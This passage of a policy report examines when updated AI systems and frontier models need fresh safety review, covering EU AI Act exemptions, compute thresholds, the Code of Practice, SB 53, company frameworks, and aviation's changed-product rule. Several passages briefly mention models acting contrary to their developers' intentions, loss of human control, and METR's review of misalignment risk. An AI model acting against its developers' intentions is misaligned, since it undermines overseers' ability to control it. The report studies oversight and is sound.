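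The committee's draft agenda for 15 December 2026 allows a formal vote for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the meeting had moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to the 15th. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the Commission still wants safety-related changes before it grants approval.

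As of early December, the committee had not voted, and the Dutch approval remained provisional. If the Commission authorises it, Tesla can offer the system in every member state. If the Commission refuses, Article 39 requires RDW to withdraw the approval after six months. Cars built under the approval before then could still go on sale in countries that had accepted it.

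## High-risk AI systems and later modifications under the EU AI Act

RDW defended its approval of FSD partly by pointing to approvals that BMW and Ford already held. Such precedents don't count under the EU AI Act. The provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, classifies the system by checking its purpose against a list of uses. Releasing new versions doesn't change the list, so each version is checked against the same uses rather than against earlier products.

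There is little evidence about enforcement or how honestly companies will classify their systems, because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

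### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the particular uses listed within these areas count, so a tool that allocates office desks is not high-risk under Annex III even though it concerns employees.

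The Digital Omnibus narrowed the product route. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only for convenience, user assistance or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. That condition helps against creep because it depends on the effects of failure, regardless of what the provider calls the system.

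For the listed uses, classification depends on intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This looks like the weakness that lets US device law treat two identical sensors differently. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit it by treating high-risk uses as intended when a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers openly promote general-purpose AI for recruitment or public-sector decisions.

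Adding a human supervisor does not take a system off the high-risk list either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company that sells software for choosing job candidates therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by leaving the final choice to a recruiter, whereas Tesla could keep FSD at Level 2 by leaving the driver in charge.

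The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if its task is limited in one of four ways. Because the provider needs to meet only one of these conditions and does not have to show separately that the risk is low, the European Commission wants all four read narrowly.

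A system performing a **narrow procedural task** may convert, file or format information without assessing it. Software at a border agency could scan visa documents, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It would lose the exception if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", or suggested what the officer should do next.

**Improving finished human work.** The system may polish a text or flag contradictions in it only after a person has completed the work. It may not materially change the result or alter the rights or economic position of the people affected.

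The exception for detecting patterns in decisions lets a system compare finished decisions with earlier ones, for example to find anomalies in how a teacher grades. It gives software a more substantive role than the other exceptions do, since the findings may lead somebody to change a decision. But a human has to review the case properly before changing the decision, and the system may not propose a new one.

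A system that performs a preparatory task may index, search or link material before anyone starts the assessment. In a benefits office, it could find the relevant legal provisions for an official, but it could not recommend whether to grant a particular claim.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions. It would normally fall under the pattern exception, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

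The European exceptions limit how much a system can contribute to a decision, which the Cures Act criteria for clinical software do not. A filing tool loses its exemption if an update makes it evaluate people, however small the update.

### Who checks an exemption

The provider decides whether an exception applies. Before releasing the system, it must document the system's intended purpose, the listed use, which exception it relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

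The Digital Omnibus kept registration but shortened the entry by removing the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system is available, both of which were in the original list (reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*). A rejected job applicant will be able to see that a provider claimed the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but not why. The summary would have helped outsiders spot doubtful claims, and it would have cost little to publish because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway. The Official Journal text nonetheless presents the change as a way to cut costs without weakening protection.

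The Act leaves a larger gap when exempt systems are updated. Its rule on reassessment covers high-risk systems that have already been through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, and exempt systems have never been through one. If an update takes an exempt system outside the exception, the high-risk duties apply, but the provider has to notice that the system is no longer exempt.

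### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), systems already assessed as high-risk need review when they undergo a substantial modification. *Update Opacity* interprets this as including any change to the intended purpose and any unforeseen change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

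Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider does not plan to distribute the changed system further. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider specified the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly, but the FDA reviews the plan. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so most providers will assess their own systems.

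The new assessment compares the system with the legal requirements rather than with its previous version, which is a clear advantage over the 510(k). Small changes can still add up between assessments if the provider judges each update separately.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

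Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, the requirements that define when it works properly, and its overall score for meeting them are all unchanged. On this test the hospital has a new system, unless the provider had specified the changes beforehand and the overall score has held up. Small steps cannot add up unnoticed, because the test allows no difference. But applied strictly, it would also mean that every measurable improvement creates a new system. The overall score combines many requirements, so a rise in one could hide a fall in another. Ferrario offers the test as a way of thinking about audits and does not try it on real systems.

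*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one by the technique used to change it. They would treat new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning or training on human feedback as substantial. This rule is easy to apply, but it is also easy to get around. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that companies may steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it so that they can argue the change is not substantial, even when the effect is identical. A test based on what the system does after the change would be harder to avoid.

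### Customers who change a system, and systems already on sale

Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, and the Digital Omnibus allows fines if it doesn't. These duties don't apply if the original company clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

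Article 111 exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that lawfully sells a single unit before the duties start can go on selling the same type and model afterwards without any certification, as long as the design stays the same.

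When the EU postponed the duties, it also moved this deadline. A company now has until December 2027 to put a hiring tool on the market and keep it outside the high-risk rules. The exemption is similar to the US treatment of medical devices on sale before May 1976, but narrower, because a competitor cannot use someone else's old system as a predicate. The main risk is a series of small design changes. Article 111 does not specify whether they should be counted together, and a system that never had an initial assessment has no documented starting point to compare them with.

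### A recruitment assistant in three versions

Suppose a company releases a recruitment assistant after December 2027 and makes it more autonomous with each version.

| Version | What the assistant does | Class | What the provider must do |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts applications by vacancy and puts CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Document the exemption and register the system |
| 2 | Scores and ranks candidates | High-risk | Meet the high-risk requirements, complete a conformity assessment, register the system and monitor it after release |
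| 3 | Rejects candidates by itself | High-risk | Almost certainly complete a new conformity assessment |

*Employment*, a European Commission page of worked examples, lists a tool like version 1 as exempt, along with software that schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register.

Version 2 is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a main input to their decision. It probably also profiles candidates, which would rule out every exception. Version 1 never had a conformity assessment, so version 2 needs a full first assessment rather than the repeat assessment required after a substantial modification. The provider can carry out this assessment itself. It must also control the quality of its training data, prepare technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and run a quality-management system.

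The difference between these two versions is less sharp than it looks in the table. The Commission exempts a searchable CV database but not a tool that searches CVs against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist, which it counts as high-risk. If the company improves the database's search until the best candidates appear first, it has built a ranking tool without adding a feature that anyone would call ranking, and its engineers may think they have only improved the search.

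Version 3 takes the recruiter out of the decision but stays in the same class, because the Act has no higher class for software that acts alone. (Other laws still apply, including EU data-protection rules on fully automated decisions.) But the change should trigger a new assessment, because the conditions of use are part of a system's intended purpose, and the original assessment would have relied on a recruiter for human oversight. If the provider had planned automatic rejection from the start, it would have had to show in the first assessment how people could oversee the rejections.

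An employer could also create version 3 by connecting version 2 to software that sends rejection emails. If that is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and must do the new assessment. If the company had put version 2 on sale before December 2027, Article 111 would have let it keep selling the ranking tool without an assessment, probably until it added automatic rejection.

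### Agents built on general-purpose models

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions, often with tools such as a browser or an email account. Many agents have no single purpose, so a list of uses is hard to apply to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, and that much depends on how regulators interpret intended use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to ask what their customers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is sensible, but it may go beyond the law. The Act distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, and the Commission's draft counts foreseeable uses as intended when the provider has not consistently excluded them.

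The draft is stricter about agents that work together. If several components jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would classify them as one system, even if each would be exempt on its own. So a company could not avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs, a second compare them with the job description and a third write the shortlist.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents, applies this to an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. It argues that someone must then be the provider of a high-risk system, and suggests that the Commission's reading could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That suggestion goes too far, because the draft covers linked actions only when they together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

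The first claim is more plausible, but it leaves open who is responsible. If the agent's maker advertises it for hiring, the maker is responsible. If the maker has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, an employer who uses the agent for it anyway may have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider. A small firm could then owe duties designed for software companies because a manager asked an agent to shortlist applicants. The main cooperation rule might not require the maker to share its documentation, although a separate rule on written agreements with suppliers could help. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that should clarify when a customer becomes the provider.

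The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. A single supervisor should be able to follow an agent through successive models more easily than 27 national authorities sharing the work. But the AI Office does not supervise an agent that another company builds on the same model, and national authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, such as the administration of justice.

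A new model may let an agent work unattended for a week instead of an hour, but the agent's class stays the same as long as its intended uses are not on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Act regulates the general-purpose model separately. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses to it, but this reclassifies systems after the fact and depends on someone noticing the new use.

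### Do the exceptions reward a modest description?

Without the exceptions, software that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications could face the same duties as software that ranks them. Small firms would pay for documents and tests that protected nobody, or would stop using harmless tools. The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly, so they cover less than they appear to. Providers have a commercial reason not to understate what their software does, because to sell a ranking tool they have to tell customers that it ranks.

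Critics can reply that the provider both writes the description and judges whether it fits. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or the customer. A company that calls its ranking "search relevance" avoids a conformity assessment, though its customers may know exactly what they are buying. Authorities can investigate, but the public register will give them only the system's purpose and the exception claimed, so they will have to choose which companies to ask for more information.

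The exceptions seem reasonable for a product at launch, when the provider has to explain its classification in writing. The criticism is stronger a year later, after dozens of updates that only the provider has assessed. Once the duties apply, authorities could examine a sample of exempt hiring tools to see whether what they do fits the exceptions. No such check exists yet, so the misclassification rate could be negligible or very high.

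## When a new version of a frontier AI model needs a new safety assessment

The EU AI Act classifies agents by intended use, but its strictest rules for the general-purpose models they run on depend on capability. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

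Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, release new versions every few months. A serious test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes weeks, so developers don't want to repeat every test for every version. They need a way to decide which versions require a full assessment and which can rely on an earlier one.

### The compute threshold

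The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it before training starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

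A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Its safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not a reason to take the model out of the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The threshold is a fixed number, like the cap on the warehouse robot, so a developer cannot get round it with small steps. But it also catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that the strict rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and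 asked the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capability. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold but had given systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. That order of priorities is a little odd, because raising the threshold would not fix its main weakness, which is how much it leaves out.

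The threshold also doesn't determine when a developer must test again. Under the Commission's broad reading of "model", a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, counts as work on the same model. A new version therefore does not automatically count as a new model, and a company could sell five successive versions of what is legally one model. The company must still assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that model's life.

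### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guideline, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this test never applies to the original developer.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a software company then trains it further. A third of the original compute is 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

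| Company's additional training | Share of original | Does it become the provider? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 5% | No |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 20% | No |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

In the last case the company has to notify the Commission and meet the obligations for models with systemic risk.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A run of 4 × 10²⁴ would then make the company a provider, even though that is less than 7% of the first developer's compute. In this example, not knowing the original figure lowers the cutoff to a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

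Successive modifications raise the problem of a moving reference point. Suppose three companies modify the model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received. If each measured its work against that version, none would cross the threshold, although total compute would have grown to 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the original. If the work were instead measured against the original developer's 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the second company's share would already come to 39%.

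The European Commission expects a modification of more than a third to change a model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. It admits that few modifications are that large at present, and its *General FAQ* refers to "exceptional circumstances". Small firms benefit because they can adapt a model to their own field without taking on duties meant for the companies that build frontier models.

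### What training compute misses

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A developer can make a model more capable in at least three ways that add little or nothing to the total:

- **Later training.** After the main run, the developer trains the model on worked examples or rewards it for correct solutions. This counts towards the total but can be cheap.
- **Tools.** A model with a browser and a place to run code can look things up, test its own work and take actions.
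- **Longer reasoning.** The developer lets the model do more computing before it answers, which happens during use.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of such gains as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement on benchmarks. For most of the techniques surveyed, this was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

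These figures come from older models, and gains from different techniques don't add up neatly. Developers also now spend much more on later training, so the compute count reflects a model's improvement better than it used to. But a modification that uses 1% of the original compute still falls far below the one-third guideline, even if it improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A company that only connects a model to new tools uses no training compute.

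### What triggers a full assessment in the EU

The Code of Practice deals with this problem much better than the threshold does. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a full assessment in four steps:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
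2. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

Developers must assess a model's safety before they put it on the market. They must repeat the assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing during use. Training compute may not reflect the gains from these changes. Developers who make such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

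A company's most capable models also need an updated report every six months. The company can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the company's range within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model for every systemic risk.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose themselves, such as a certain amount of time or computing.

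This is a good defence against creep, because the developer has to check whether the reasons in its last report still hold, however small the latest update was. Ten minor updates that together undermine those reasons should trigger a new assessment. The six-month rule covers cases where nobody notices the change. It is sensible to let developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but they can then rely on an old test result for several versions.

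The developer also decides whether a change is material. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies don't have to disclose judgements such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ. The AI Office can challenge a developer's judgement because it receives the full reports, but it would struggle to hold two companies to the same standard.

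### Relying on a reference model

The Code uses incremental classification in its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can justify a lighter assessment by comparing its model with a safe reference model, separately for each systemic risk.

A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the safety chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or if a full assessment found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

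So the reference need not have had a full assessment if it is old enough. US device law treats predicates from before May 1976 in much the same way. In most other respects the Code is stricter than the test of substantial equivalence:

| Question | 510(k) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Must the reference have had a full assessment? | No | Yes, unless it was on the market before 10 July 2025 |
| Can it be a competitor's product? | Yes | Only with access to all the necessary information, including the model's parameters |
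| What must stay the same? | Intended use | The ways in which the risk could plausibly cause harm |
| Can the new product be more capable? | Yes, if it is as safe and effective | Only slightly, and without materially increasing the risk |
| Can the technology differ? | Yes, if it raises no different safety questions | Yes, if no known difference would foreseeably increase the risk materially |
| Who decides before release? | The FDA | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
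| Can the new product become a reference? | Yes | Apparently only after its own full assessment |
| What if the reference turns out to be unsafe? | A maker's recall does not disqualify it | The developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped |

The limit on capability matters most. The new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that add no material risk. The exception for reference models from before July 2025 could therefore cover a cheap, less capable new model, but not one at today's frontier.

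The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons, through a rule that the 510(k) lacks. A newer model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and a model that qualifies as similarly safe may skip parts of that assessment. On this reading, a developer could compare model B with model A but could not then compare model C with model B.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Siméon Campos gives an example of how the clause should work. Anthropic might train a large model, Opus, alongside the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little more work to do on them. Fully assessing the smaller models would waste effort because they are less capable than one that has already passed a full assessment.

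For the risk in question, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report. It still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and explain the comparison to the AI Office.

If the benchmarks are so easy that the old and new models both score 98%, the comparison can't show how much better the new one is at harder tasks. The chapter's text also tells developers to consider "affordances", which include access to tools, when they look for differences that might increase the risk. The Future of Life Institute's online copy leaves that word out of the condition, although it does specify that benchmarks must cover both general and risk-specific capabilities. A developer that followed the online copy could give an old model new tools and find no difference in the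 model itself.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due no later than the release (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and any later training by the developer counts toward that total.

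The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a report. Outsiders can then at least hold a company to its own criteria, but two companies with different criteria could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

California has no quick way to settle the matter. Earlier drafts of the law would have let the state's Attorney General adjust its definitions through regulations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions.

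New York's RAISE Act uses much the same trigger. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, including the required report on new and substantially modified models. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

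Both states require disclosure rather than the full assessment required by the EU Code. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but it largely chooses which tests to run, and when to repeat them, under its own framework.

### How the companies changed their own triggers

The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used numbers. They measured growth in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Later versions rely more on judgement:

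| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2024: a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements. 2026: regular risk reports every three to six months, with more analysis for significantly more capable models |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: every new frontier model, plus updates with unexpectedly large gains and major changes in how people can use a model |
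| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: the first release of a frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's 2024 policy usefully compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Suppose the company released two successive models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. Neither would reach the threshold of four times when compared with its predecessor, but the second would have nine times the effective compute of the last model assessed, so it would need a full assessment.

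The companies had reasons to give up fixed multiples of effective compute, which is hard to calculate and became a worse guide once developers began to get large gains from longer reasoning. The newer triggers also cover changes that the old ones would have missed. OpenAI's rule, for example, covers changes in how people can use a model. But the newer triggers are much harder to enforce. An outsider with the right figures could have told whether a company had kept its promise to test at every doubling, but whether a change is "meaningful" or "unexpectedly large" depends on the company's own judgment and expectations.

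### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report in which a company describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, responded that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency, though companies publish them voluntarily.

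When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation. He said it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model, in intelligence. OpenAI also started a web page with some safety results for its models.

Whether a new version needs a new safety assessment depends on which model it is compared with. On SWE-bench Verified, then a leading test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. That was well above the 33.2% scored by GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on, but below the 69.1% scored by o3.

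OpenAI's choice of o3 as the comparison was reasonable, since a model weaker than one already assessed is unlikely to bring new dangers. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so the first GPT-4.1 customers could not yet read the assessment that the company later relied on. Had the EU Code existed then, OpenAI could probably have made the same comparison, but it would have had to justify it in a report to the AI Office.

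OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, and treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this level required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the company might have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

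OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts' judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The Midas Project's reading is somewhat persuasive, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous just as the rule starts to constrain it has an obvious interest in the milder meaning. OpenAI's reading is also plausible, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to misuse its hacking skills. Nothing in the dispute shows that the release caused harm. The dispute does show a weakness in SB 53. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company write them, so a vague promise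 is safer for the company than a precise one.

### How big a step was Claude Fable 5.2?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

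The new record was therefore 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.36 years, ahead of the old one. That is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. Suppose a regulator required a full assessment for any model more than 10 points above its reference. (No regulator has such a rule.) The result would depend on the reference:

| Reference | Its score | Difference | Full assessment? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
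| GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | About 174 | About 0 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder | 169 | 5 | No |
| The best model a year before GPT-6 Astra, estimated from the trend | About 155 | About 19 | Yes |

If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year in three equal steps, each new model would be about 4.7 points above the last. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would never require a full assessment, even after three years, when the frontier would have risen 42 points. If the regulator used a fixed reference, the third model would exceed the limit because it would be 14 points above that reference.

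The EU Code would rule out some of these comparisons. Anthropic could not use either of OpenAI's models as a reference without full access to it, including its parameters, so it would have to use one of its own. A model that set a record by 5 points would probably fail the benchmark condition unless Anthropic could show that the increase added no material risk.

A single index can't show whether a new version needs a new safety assessment. A model might gain 5 points mostly by getting better at mathematics, which would matter little for public safety, or by getting better at breaking into computers. A regulator would need to score each dangerous capability separately and measure the change since the last full assessment.

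Small capability gains matter more when a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A developer that has shown its safeguards work may be able to reuse much of that evidence for the next model. A finding that depends on limited capability gets weaker each time the models improve, and METR's finding was about the risk as of July, before Fable 5.2.

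## Rules meant to stop capability from creeping past review

The cases differ in who classifies the product and what they compare it with:

| Case | Who classifies | Compared with | How capability could grow | What stopped it, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants and surgical robots (US) | The FDA | An earlier device | Chains of predicates | The FDA need not look past the latest predicate |
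| Diagnostic AI (US) | The FDA | An earlier program of the same broad type | Broad device types | Tests on the new task, and the refusal of a wide exemption |
| Clinical decision software (US) | The developer | Four legal criteria | Better models behind advice that a doctor can review | Limits on data work, but no limit on capability exists |
| Tesla's FSD (US) | The manufacturer | Levels of driving automation | Updates, with the driver still in charge | California's permits never applied |
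| Tesla's FSD (Europe) | A national authority | UN rules for driver assistance | Exemptions and a wider assistance category | Other governments secured a lower speed margin |
| High-risk AI (EU) | The provider | A list of uses | Updates to exempt systems | The list is fixed, but the duties start only in December 2027 |
| Frontier models (EU) | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Its last full assessment or a reference model | Later training and new tools | A new assessment once the old reasons no longer hold |
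| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, with Boeing staff acting for it | The previous 737 | New versions and a software change | A rule on accumulated change missed the software |

Aviation is the most useful case for judging rules for comparing new versions with earlier ones, because its regulators wrote such a rule specifically to address accumulated small changes, and the 737 MAX later tested it.

### Aviation's rule on accumulated change

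An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design, and can have it amended for each new version. The FAA tightened the conditions for amendments in 2000. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that it did so because small changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

The changed-product rule, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, works together with a separate section on new certificates:

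1. If a change is so extensive that it needs a "substantially complete investigation", the maker must apply for a new type certificate. The FAA calls such a change substantial.
2. If not, the FAA decides whether the change is significant. It automatically is if the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction change, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.
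3. If the change is not significant, the maker may follow older safety rules.
4. If it is significant, the changed and affected parts must meet current rules, unless doing so would be impractical or add little to safety.

The second step protects against creep by requiring the FAA to consider each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". A maker should therefore gain nothing by dividing a large change into five small ones. A 510(k) reviewer is not required to consider earlier changes in this way.

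But finding a change significant only determines which edition of the rules applies to the changed parts. Only a substantial change leads to a review of the whole aircraft, and the regulation on substantial changes refers to the "proposed change", which could mean just the latest step. Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an advisory group that the FAA drew mainly from industry, called the official guidance on the point of comparison "silent, confusing, or conflicting", so that point was least certain for the strictest threshold.

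The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 1967 design. JATR found that FAA staff had no doubt it qualified for an amended certificate. The guidance on substantial changes concentrated on large structural alterations and did not count new software or a changed role for the crew. It also gave no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety standards. According to The Columbian, the FAA had repeatedly excused new 737 variants from current cockpit standards because the aircraft had proved largely safe in service. That was a respectable reason, since decades of flights are better evidence than most products ever have, but the flights were by earlier variants.

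### How MCAS passed as part of an older function

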